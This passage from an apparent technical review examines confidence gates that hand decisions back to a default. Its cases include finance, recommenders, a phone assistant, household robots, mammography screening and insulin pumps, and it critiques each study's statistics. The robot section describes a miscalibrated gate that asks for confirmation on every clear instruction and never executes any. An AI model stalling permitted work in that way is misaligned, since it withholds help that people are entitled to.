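Sakurai and colleagues tested their system at 61 decision times from FAR-Trans, a public benchmark for recommending financial assets. Their score is the share of hits, meaning decisions that are not misselections. The table gives the score at each threshold they tried. The last column is the change in the score divided by the share of decisions in which the gate newly rejects the proposal, which is the average gain from replacing one such proposal with the default.

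| Threshold | Gating rate | Score | Gain per newly rejected proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0% | 0.5191 | – |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.5491 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.5626 | +0.08 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.5439 | −0.12 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0.5155 | −0.16 |
| Always the default | 100% | 0.5235 | +0.03 |

The last column is meaningful because the gate does not affect later proposals. The selector retrains on the computed results of all three objectives, whichever one the system executed.

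Without a gate, the selector did slightly worse than always using the default, so the system's advantage depends on the gate. Replacing the selector's proposals with the default improved results when the confidence score was below 0.2 and worsened them when it was between 0.2 and 0.4, as one would expect from a useful score. But the default also did slightly better than the highest-confidence proposals, those scoring 0.4 or more. The selector may have been overconfident there, or the difference may be chance, since each row covers only about 9 to 16 decisions.

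Part of the gain from rejecting the least confident proposals may come from a start-up period that a running system goes through only once. The selector learns only from completed six-month results, so it has no benchmark cases to learn from at the first 13 decision times. Sakurai and colleagues do not explain what it proposes then. If its confidence in those early proposals is low, they account for most of the 24% that a threshold of 0.1 rejects.

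### Problems with the portfolio result

A more basic problem is that the scores reported by Sakurai and colleagues don't fit their own definition. Their hindsight oracle always picks the objective that turned out best, so by that definition it can never miss and should score 1, but they report 0.6150. If each of 61 decisions is a hit or a miss, every score must also be a multiple of 1/61, but none of the reported scores is. The gate's 0.5626, for example, lies between 34/61 (0.5574) and 35/61 (0.5738).

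The significance test doesn't fit the definition either. The researchers repeatedly drew 61 decision times at random, with replacement, recalculated the gate's advantage over the default, and put the probability of a positive average advantage at 99.86%. The measured advantage of 0.0391 is equivalent to 2.4 hits. Even if the gate had won three decisions and lost none, nearly 5% of draws would contain none of those three and so show no advantage, which would limit the probability to about 95%. The scores probably average something finer than one hit or miss per decision, perhaps the results of several portfolios, but Sakurai and colleagues do not describe such a measure. Comparisons between policies may still be fair if the same measure applies to all of them, but the scores can't be used to calculate a misselection rate.

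The test also treats the decision times as independent. Sakurai and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, and offer the test as a practical check on whether a few outliers produced the result. The 61 six-month windows span only 146 weeks, so at most five could fit without overlapping. One unusual half-year can therefore affect a dozen or more neighbouring decisions, and the reported 95% interval for the advantage, 0.0118 to 0.0706, is probably too narrow.

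The main threshold, 0.2, scored highest of the five in the sweep, and this result has not been confirmed on separate data. The five scores average 0.538, so picking one of these thresholds at random would have gained 0.015 over the default on average, instead of the 0.039 gained at 0.2. A stricter test would choose the threshold using earlier decisions and score it on later ones.

The next table compares the system with other policies on the same decisions.

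| Policy | Score | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selector with gate at 0.2 | 0.5626 | 45.9% |
| Always downside-risk (the default) | 0.5235 | 0% |
| Always risk-adjusted | 0.4850 | 0% |
| Always return-seeking | 0.4765 | 0% |
| Fixed rule without learning | 0.5433 | 47.5% |
| Language model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.5173 | 59.0% |
| Hindsight oracle | 0.6150 | 82.0% |

A fixed rule that chose an objective from the same market statistics achieved half of the gated system's advantage over the default and switched at nearly the same rate. The gated system changed objective 28 times for an advantage equivalent to 2.4 hits, or about 12 changes per hit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on trading costs, but Sakurai and colleagues do not report these or the portfolios' returns. The experiment does not show that the threshold or the cap reduces switching, because it includes no switch rates at other thresholds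 and no test of the cap.

### Hospital records and online shops

Doku tested confidence gates on much larger datasets. One contains 10,000 hospital stays, and a model assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. The system is meant to process confident assignments automatically and send the rest to manual review. The table converts the reported coverage and accuracy into approximate numbers of stays.

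| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | 3,480 | 6,520 |
| 0.2 | 84% | 38.7% | 3,250 | 5,150 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | 1,480 | 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 690 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 280 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 89 | 1 |

Accuracy rises with each stricter threshold, so the score ranks these cases well, but a threshold of 0.6 sends about 2,800 correct assignments to manual review along with 6,400 wrong ones. Doku considers 0.6 plausible for low-risk cases and the strictest threshold close to what fully automated decisions on the clearest cases would need. The strictest threshold produced one error in about 90 stays, a sample small enough that the true error rate could still be about 5%. The pathways are patterns an algorithm found in the records, so a correct assignment does not imply that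 the patient received the right care.

Low coverage can also make a gate look better than it is. Doku compared a learned model with a rule based only on visit length, using 20,000 visits to the online shop RetailRocket, of which 740 led to a purchase. The rule put 30% of visits in its high-confidence group, and 10.24% of those led to a purchase, compared with 80% and 4.40% for the learned model. Doku prefers the learned model because a gate that excludes most visits has little practical use.

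The rule's group contains about 614 purchases in 6,000 visits, and the model's group contains about 704 in 16,000. The model's group has 10,000 more visits but only about 90 more purchases. If acting on a visit costs the shop money, such as a discount, the simple rule may be the better way to choose which visits to act on.

Purchases are also an imperfect measure of success. On another shopping dataset, Yoochoose, the purchase rate rose from 1.73% to 3.40% to 11.57% across three confidence groups, so the score identifies likely buyers, but they might have bought without any intervention. To find out whether the gate picks visits where acting helps, a shop would have to act on some visits at random and compare the results. Doku ran no such experiment and lists this as a limitation.

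### When conditions change after training

Ranking cases by confidence is harder when conditions differ from those in the training data. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) is an early study of this problem. The learned policy chose the picture quality for each segment of a video stream, and the default was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already stored.

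One study compared three uncertainty signals: how unusual the observed conditions were, how much several trained policies disagreed about the next action, and how much several estimates of future reward disagreed. The system switched to a simple default policy only when the uncertainty persisted. Training on one of six network datasets and testing on another gave 30 mismatched pairs. On these pairs, the learned policy could do worse than the default, and switching to the default limited the damage. When training and test conditions matched, the learned policy did best without a safeguard, because unnecessary switches reduced its advantage.

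Later work supports using disagreement as a warning signal, although it doesn't solve the problem. Doku trained a model on early film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and tested it on 20,000 later ones. The main confidence score was the number of ratings the user had given or the film had received, whichever was smaller. The table shows the root-mean-square error, in stars, of the predictions that remained after each gate rejected the least confident ones.

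| Share rejected | Count of ratings | Recency of ratings | Disagreement of five models | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.023 | 1.021 | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.003 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.034 | 1.017 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.018 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

With the count, the error of the predictions the gate kept fell until it had rejected 10% of all predictions, and then rose. The figures imply that the next 15% it rejected had an error of about 0.95, well below the average, so by then the gate was discarding some of the best predictions.

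The same kind of score worked when the uncertainty came from missing data instead of changing tastes. When Doku held out whole users, so that the model knew nothing about them, the score counted only the ratings each film had received. Rejecting the 25% of predictions with the lowest counts reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012, and the error fell at every step. For held-out films, rejecting the same share reduced the error only from 1.068 to 1.062.

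Under drift, recency alone lowered the error, but combining recency with counts raised it to 1.043 at 25% rejection. Doku attributes this increase to the counts, which make the wrong predictions look safe under drift. A classifier for detecting predictions with unusually large errors also did worse on the later ratings, where it ranked such a prediction above an ordinary one 62% of the time, compared with 71% on the training data.

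Doku also tried updating the count-based gate as new ratings arrived. The test divided the later ratings into four blocks, and each update used the previous block. At 15% rejection, the average error was 1.032 with updates and 1.028 without, which Doku reports as a deterioration. But the whole difference comes from the first block, where the two methods should have given the same result because there was no earlier block to learn from. The errors were practically equal over the other three blocks. Updating therefore did not help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. Doku acknowledges that the evidence that these gates fail under drift comes mainly from this one dataset.

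### Rejecting a whole correction

A gate can also determine once whether to adopt a model, rather than screening each of its proposals. In *RAEGL*, Guo (2026) starts with a validated forecasting model and considers adding a correction that treats groups of countries differently. The correction applies either to all forecasts or to none.

The researcher fits possible corrections on one period, picks the best on a second and tests it on a third. To pass, the correction must have helped in the second period. In the third, its gain must reach a minimum size, be positive in every year and be unlikely to arise by chance. To check the last condition, the researcher shuffles the group labels among countries within each year and repeats the entire search, because trying many corrections makes it more likely that one will look good by luck.

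Guo tested a regional correction to forecasts of energy intensity, the energy a country uses per unit of economic output, on World Bank data. Only 48 of 1,000 shuffles did as well as the correction, just few enough for it to pass the shuffle test. The gate still rejected it because its gain was less than half the required minimum and was negative in one of the two years. In the later test period, the correction would have reduced the error by about 0.17%, from 0.055576 to 0.055483. The 95% interval for this gain includes zero, and forecasts would have improved for 105 countries and worsened for 94, so rejecting the correction lost very little accuracy, if any.

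The main evidence of avoided harm comes from forecasts of carbon emissions. One correction, which used clusters of countries, reduced the error by 0.0115 on validation data but raised it by 0.0960, or about 0.9%, in the later period. Another reduced the error by 0.001745 on validation data but later raised it by 0.0239. Guo credits the fallback with avoiding both losses, but the minimum gain required for this dataset was 0.0100, which blocks only the second, less harmful correction. The full gate might have blocked the first too, but this dataset had no separate period on which to run it.

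In four supporting tests with different starting years, choosing by validation alone adopted one harmful correction. The gate rejected all four corrections, which avoided the harmful one but also missed three small gains. In six tests with severe shifts, the gate again rejected every correction, although none was harmful. With limited training data, validation alone adopted three harmful corrections in 15 runs, and an earlier version of the gate adopted one. Requiring a positive result in every year prevented that error, but the gate then adopted no corrections in any run.

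The only correction that any version of the gate reportedly adopted on real data was the harmful one. A rule that always rejected corrections would have done at least as well in these tests, so they show the value of the default but cannot show that the gate recognises a useful correction.

Guo uses 4,410 trials with synthetic data. When group differences were strong and stable, the gate adopted the correction in 97.2% of runs. Under high drift it never adopted the correction, while choosing by validation alone increased the error by 0.1581 on average. Under moderate drift it adopted the correction in 35.6% of runs, with a small average gain. These trials used a modified gate that also checked how much data supported each group, so they don't show how the original gate would behave. Guo acknowledges this and reports no variation between random seeds.

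### Successes lost along with failures

The success rate among accepted proposals can rise while the number of successes falls. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that watches how someone uses a phone, predicts what they want to do next and offers to do it. A language model rates each prediction from 0 to 1, and the assistant withholds any rated below a threshold. The researchers ran the remaining tasks on an emulated phone.

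The reported success rate rose from 22.7% without a gate to 29.4% at a threshold of 0.6 and 34.6% at 0.8. These rates exclude withheld tasks, which the table includes in its figures per 100 predictions.

| Threshold | Tasks offered | Successes | Failures | Successes lost | Failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.7 | 77.3 | – | – |
| 0.6 | 40 | 11.8 | 28.2 | 10.9 | 49.1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 17.9 | 68.1 |

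At a threshold of 0.6, the gate removes nearly half the successes and almost two thirds of the failures. About 18% of the withheld tasks would have succeeded, compared with 29% of those offered, so the confidence score only weakly separates good predictions from bad ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the loss from a failure to the gain from a success. If withholding a task brings neither loss nor gain, the threshold of 0.6 is better than no gate when this ratio is above about 0.22. Above 0.36, the threshold of 0.8 is better than 0.6. Above 0.53, the assistant should offer nothing, because even its most confident predictions fail too often.

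Yan and colleagues did not measure these effects. In normal use, a person would have to accept each suggestion before the assistant acts, so some bad predictions would only distract the user for a moment. People would probably also reject some predictions that the emulator executed. The researchers leave a study with real users to future work.

The instructions to the rating model describe predictions scored 0.8 or more as safe to offer, but only about a third of those tasks succeeded, so a high score is not a probability of success. One reason is that the model rates the prediction before the assistant attempts the task. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the person's true intention, the assistant completed only 47.6% of tasks. A score that measures only whether the assistant understood the person cannot detect most failures during execution.

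The success rate without a gate is also uncertain. The figure of 22.7% matches a version of the assistant built on a Llama model, but the gate experiment reportedly used a Qwen model, whose success rate without a gate was 20.9%. If 20.9% is the correct baseline, the threshold of 0.6 would lose 9.1 successes per 100 predictions instead of 10.9.

### Robots that ask before acting

A robot can ask about a doubtful instruction instead of refusing it, but a gate can make it ask about every instruction. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studied a robot whose language model could execute, ask about or refuse instructions that were clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The penalty was 20 points for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 0 for a correct decision.

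The gate estimates how likely each of the four conditions is by combining ten sampled answers from the language model with separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Derner fitted the gate on 432 household instructions and left it unchanged for the tests, which covered other household instructions, two new settings (a production cell and a delivery robot) and TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The table gives the average cost per instruction across six configurations (three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step).

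| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV | Unsafe instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0 of 852 |
| Ten sampled answers only | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 | 0 of 852 |
| Conformal rule on the ten answers | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0 of 852 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 | 4 of 852 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 | 1 of 852 |
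| Robot plan without a gate | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 | 3 of 852 |

The 852 decisions come from 142 unsafe instructions, each tested in six configurations. Although none were executed with the gate, the true execution rate for any one configuration could still be about 2%. The language models rarely executed such instructions even without the gate, and the difference between four executions without it and none with it is not statistically significant. The gate's measured benefit therefore comes almost entirely from reducing other errors, such as acting on an ambiguous instruction when the robot should have asked.

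The gate also missed opportunities to act, executing 72% of clear household instructions compared with 92% for the direct prompt. It needed 11 model answers per decision instead of one. Outside the household setting, its advantage over the prompt that states the costs was statistically significant in only two of the six configurations, and the conformal rule did about as well as the combined estimate.

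The version that uses only the ten sampled answers shows how a gate becomes far too cautious. It counts how many answers name each condition and adds a small number $\nu$ to each count, so that a condition nobody named keeps some probability. If all ten answers are "clear", each of the other three conditions gets a probability of $\nu/(10+4\nu)$. Executing an ambiguous, impossible or unsafe instruction costs 5, 3 or 20, so the expected cost of executing is

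$$\frac{28\,\nu}{10+4\nu}.$$

The expected cost of asking is exactly 1 for any $\nu$, so executing has a lower expected cost only if $\nu$ is below $5/12$, or about 0.417. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the household data gave $\nu=0.447$. The expected cost of executing was then 1.06, so the robot asked even when all ten answers were that the instruction was clear. It never executed a clear instruction in any test. Claude Haiku without reasoning, with $\nu=0.562$, had the same problem.

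This caution was reasonable in the household tests, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 such votes were right, but the robot still asked about every one. Its average cost there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt. With $\nu$ at 0.398, the next lower value that Derner tried, it would have been only 0.039. When Derner resampled the household data, the fitted value for Gemma fell above the limit about half the time, so a tiny difference in the calibration data could determine whether the robot was useful.

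The combined estimate avoids this jump because the ratings still vary when all ten answers agree. With this estimate, the robot executed between 89% and 100% of the instructions with unanimous "clear" votes in the new settings, depending on the configuration. A reasoning step also helped by making the sampled answers more accurate, and the fitted $\nu$ was then far below the limit for all three models.

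Derner left the fitted gate unchanged during the tests, but picked it from 120 variants using a rule defined after some test results were known. The selection used only household calibration data. The new settings came from the same study. A language model from the same family as one of the tested models drafted their items, and one person checked the labels. No robot carried out any of the plans, and a script answered the system's questions. Someone who runs such a robot could track how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. Derner suggests that a rising rate is a sign of overcaution, but has not tested this in use.

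## Trials and monitored use in medicine

Recorded data show what a gate would have let through, but not whether people would ignore it, work around it or switch it off. Two medical uses show how people respond. In breast-cancer screening, software advises radiologists only on scans it classifies with high confidence. In diabetes care, insulin pumps dose automatically until a reading leaves set limits, then return control to the wearer.

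### The PRAIM study

In Germany's screening programme for women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either finds them suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women who attended 12 of the programme's sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, called PRAIM, tested commercial software from the company Vara, whose staff took part in the research.

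The software uses separate models for two kinds of advice, and each scores a scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tags the scan as normal in the radiologist's worklist if its score is below a threshold. The other, tuned to raise few false alarms, activates a "safety net" if its score is above a separate threshold. If the radiologist then judges the scan unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist either changes the assessment or rejects the alert. On all other scans the software gives no advice. Radiologists still read every scan, though a normal tag could speed up the reading.

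The developers used older data to set thresholds that would tag about 60% of scans as normal and arm the safety net for 1.5%. They chose the thresholds to meet these coverage targets rather than calculating them from payoffs. In PRAIM, the software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal and armed the safety net for 1.5%, so it had confident advice for about 58%. Other screening researchers have also set thresholds by coverage. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to add AI to screening, lists a simulation with a cutoff chosen in advance to exclude about half of all examinations.

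Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer that displays the software's advice, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the viewer. There were 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists had used the software.

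### More cancers found, with little change in recalls

The raw rates and the rates after statistical adjustment differ considerably.

| Measure | AI group, raw | Control, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalls that found cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

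After adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Their recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the interval runs from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, so recalls may not have changed.

The safety-net counts support the gain in detection without a comparison between groups. The software showed its alert on 2,233 scans that a radiologist had judged unsuspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. This amounts to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues state that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be slightly too strong, because a suspicion from either radiologist was enough for a consensus conference, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the cancers unaided.

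More than half of the gain was *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Treating the additional in situ cases early may prevent invasive cancers, or it may be unnecessary. Follow-up data on *interval cancers*, which are found between two screening rounds, can help settle this. Eisemann and colleagues expected the follow-up to take two to three years.

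The normal tags were slightly less reliable than the detection rate suggests. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women despite a normal tag and found 20 cancers among them. Leaving all scans tagged normal unread would have missed those cancers but spared the other 1,885 women a false alarm, or about 94 women for each missed cancer. When this scenario was calculated for the whole study, the AI group's adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's and its recall rate was 15.0% lower, while the number of scans to read fell by 56.7%. The calculation cannot include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

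A tag could also make radiologists less attentive. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 on the rest. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 tagged scans. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among their 154,891 tagged scans, but they found 20. The numbers are small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Radiologists in the AI group also did not simply defer to the tag, since they recalled 12.3 per 1,000 tagged women, compared with 10.8 in the control group. But the gap is a good reason to check tagged scans for interval cancers.

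### What the radiologists' choice leaves open

Radiologists could see the normal tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged scans with the AI viewer and then opened the rest in their usual software. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because a suspicious scan was easier to discuss at the conference if everyone had annotated it in the same program. As a result, the control group received a disproportionate share of women with cancer.

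Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had a normal tag, and weighted the examination by the probability of the opposite assignment. If a team of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90% of its tagged scans, each of those scans gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10% gets 0.9, so the two sets have equal total weight. Scans from a team that always or never used the AI viewer get a weight of zero.

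The adjustment reversed the difference in recall rates. The AI group had more tagged scans, which rarely lead to a recall, so correcting for the tag alone should have raised its recall rate relative to the control group. The correction for differences between teams must have outweighed that effect. The finding that recalls did not increase therefore depends heavily on the statistical model.

As a check, the researchers replaced the software with a placebo intervention in the same model. The estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which does not rule out a bias more than half as large as the reported gain. Without random assignment, the study would understate the software's benefit if radiologists also tended to move the most suspicious of the untagged scans to their usual viewer, and overstate it if they used the AI viewer more when they had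 time to read carefully.

### Confidence gating and risk triage

The best trial evidence on screening concerns triage by risk score, which gives the most human attention to the scans with the highest risk of cancer. A confidence gate differs because it gives the most attention to the scans on which the software is least sure. If the software reliably put the chance of cancer at 95%, triage would send the scan to two radiologists, but a confidence gate could recall the woman without a radiologist reading it. In PRAIM, confidence meant a very low score from one model or a very high score from the other, and the software only gave advice.

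*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. For each mammogram, their model produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. If the uncertainty was low, the probability alone determined whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the scan as usual. The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region, which is highest when that probability is one half.

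The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The software was certain about 38% of scans. The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 per 1,000 instead of 23.9. It would have missed one cancer that screening had found, an in situ carcinoma, because the software was wrongly certain that the scan was normal. The first radiologist had also judged the scan normal, and only the second had found it suspicious.

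These examinations took place between 2003 and 2018. If the software would have recalled a woman but the radiologists did not, she had no further tests at the time, so any cancer she had appears in the records only if someone found it later. Verboom also told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists made more mistakes on the scans the software was unsure about. Passing these scans to radiologists helps only if they still do better on them than the software, the condition Madras and colleagues set out.

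CoDoC, an earlier system, addressed that condition by learning from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to leave the decision to the clinical routine. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that in one scenario based on British mammograms, false positives fell by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, while the share of missed cancers stayed the same. It described the medical settings as hypothetical.

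Such thresholds may not carry over to live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated another Google system, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites, where it ran without influencing care. The researchers found a distribution shift in the new cases and had to recalibrate the threshold. If the software had been deciding alone, a confident error could have affected a patient's care before anyone noticed the shift.

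The Swedish trial MASAI randomised 105,934 women to AI risk triage or standard double reading. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* called it the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results. Under triage, one radiologist read scans with a risk score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with triage and 1.76 with double reading. This reassuring result does not extend to systems in which software decides alone when it is confident, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial.

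A study in Córdoba, Spain, did remove radiologists from part of the process, again based on risk. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the software classed low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Among 31,301 women, this strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.3 and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each additional cancer. Skipping scans cannot reveal cancers, so the increase must come from the software's support on the scans that radiologists read. The two changes would need to be tested separately to show the effect of triage alone.

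### Insulin pumps that return control to the wearer

Most automated insulin pumps use fixed control algorithms rather than learned models. They leave automatic mode when sensor data or glucose values fall outside set limits, not when a confidence score is low. They are still useful evidence because the wearer experiences the effects of the default each time the pump reverts to it.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first commercial pump of this kind. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* identifies its algorithm as proportional-integral-derivative control, a standard method in engineering. If $e(t)$ is the gap between measured and target glucose, such a controller calculates its output as

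$$u(t)=K_P\,e(t)+K_I\int_0^t e(s)\,ds+K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to the current gap, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. Designers choose the constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$.

According to *Current Diabetes Technology*, the 670G in automatic mode adjusts background insulin every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. The wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal and calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompts for one. In manual mode, the pump delivers background insulin on a preset programme, and the wearer has to correct high readings.

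One automatic safeguard remains in manual mode. The pump can stop insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose is due to reach a preset low, and restart it once glucose has recovered. The pause can only be brief, because glucose rises without insulin. The safeguard also depends on the same sensor as automatic mode, so if the pump has left automatic mode for lack of sensor data, the wearer loses this protection as well.

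The main study of the 670G, which had no control group, followed 94 adults and 30 adolescents before and during three months of use. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that time in the target range, 3.9 to 10 mmol/l, rose from 69% to 74% in adults and from 60% to 67% in adolescents. The increase was a little over an hour a day for adults and more than an hour and a half for adolescents. A similar study, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children 7–13 Years*, compared two weeks in manual mode with the following three months in automatic mode. Changes in the children's routines or their experience with the pump over those months could also have affected the results.

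Its successor, the 780G, rarely leaves automatic mode. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users averaged 0.9 exits a week and spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode. Of those exits, the pump's own limits triggered 0.4 a week and users triggered 0.5. Users in *MiniMed 780G™ advanced hybrid closed-loop system performance in Egyptian patients* averaged a similar 1.0 exits a week but spent only 85.3% of their time in automatic mode.

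Dividing the time outside automatic mode by the number of exits gives about 11 hours per exit in the first group and 25 in the second. Some of that time may be gaps in wearing the sensor rather than slow returns after an exit. Even so, the number of exits is a poor guide to how long people go without automatic control. A pump that exits twice a week for an hour each time leaves its user without automatic control for less time than one that exits once a week for a day.

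### Why fewer exits cannot take all the credit

The Egyptian users' time in the target range rose from 63.5% to 81.5% after they started using automatic mode. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports 72.3% time in range for more than 100,000 users of the 780G in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who spent 90% of their time in automatic mode. The Egyptian users spent less time in automatic mode but had better glucose results. The two groups may differ in many ways, but this pattern alone makes it unsafe to credit staying in automatic mode for good results.

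Simple arithmetic limits how much fewer exits can contribute. Let $a$ be the share of time in automatic mode, and let $R_A$ and $R_M$ be the shares of time in the target range in automatic and manual mode. The overall share is

$$R=a\,R_A+(1-a)\,R_M.$$

If automatic mode is 10 percentage points better than manual mode, raising $a$ from 70% to 94% adds only 2.4 points. If the overall share rose by eight points after a change of pump, the other 5.6 points would need another explanation.

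The 780G has several features that could reduce exits from automated mode. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* notes that it has adaptive insulin limits and can use a newer sensor that needs no finger-prick calibration. A new sensor can reduce both exits and user effort. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* describes how the system also gives automatic correction doses when background insulin has reached its limit and glucose is still too high. These doses lower glucose directly, and since high glucose can trigger an exit, better control may cause fewer exits rather than result from them.

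A trial called FLAIR compared the 670G directly with the newer algorithm in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that with the newer one, participants spent more time in the target range and similar time with low glucose, and had fewer system alerts. This is better evidence than a comparison of separate user groups, but it still tests the new algorithm as a whole. To isolate the effect of exits from automatic mode, researchers would have to give people the same pump, sensor and dosing rules and randomly vary only the limits at which that mode ends.

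### Benefits that people never receive

Replay studies have to assume how people respond to a system's proposals. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, just over half. About 19% of the accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. If the same share of rejected alerts involved cancer, they would include about 220 cases, more than the safety net found. The true number is probably much lower, because radiologists presumably rejected the weaker alerts, and many rejections will have spared women unnecessary tests. A replay that assumed radiologists would follow every alert would have counted any cancers among the rejected alerts as found.

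Technical faults and eligibility criteria can prevent software from assessing some examinations. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen in which software could prompt another review after radiologists had decided against a recall. The study found 11 additional cancers among 10,889 women. But an old coding error ended the mammographers' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the images of 4,992 other women never reached the software. Radiologists had found cancer at almost the same rate in these women as in those unaffected by the error. If the software would have helped both groups equally, the error prevented four or five further detections. The software also excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its criteria.

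The benefit of an insulin pump's automatic mode can shrink over time. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children and adolescents who started on a pump with this mode. They spent an average of 78% of the time in automatic mode after four weeks, 69% after three months and 63% after six. They wore their glucose sensors 85%, 83% and 79% of the time, so reduced sensor wear explains only part of the decline. If the benefit per hour in automatic mode stayed the same, the total benefit fell by about a fifth between the first month and the sixth.

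Six of the 71 gave up automatic mode within six months and four more stopped using the system later, 14% in all. Their glucose control beforehand did not differ significantly from the others', so doctors could not have used it to predict who would stop. Replaying glucose records would have meant assuming that all 71 left automatic mode on. Exit counts can also mislead, because someone who has permanently given up automatic mode has no further exits to record.

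## Records from infrastructure and software in service

Learned systems that run servers, cooling plants and databases usually fall back to the hand-written rules they replaced. Engineers know how those rules perform and can often run them alongside the learned system. Most published results date from before 2025, and most come from the companies that built the systems.

### Repairing cloud servers

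When a server in a cloud data centre stops responding, the virtual machines that customers run on it may stop too. The operator can reboot the server, which is quick if nothing is seriously wrong, or redeploy the virtual machines to another server, which is safer but needs spare capacity. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that learned from past failures how to choose between the two. The system handles the 55% of cases in which diagnostics give no clear answer and the server does not recover before a timeout.

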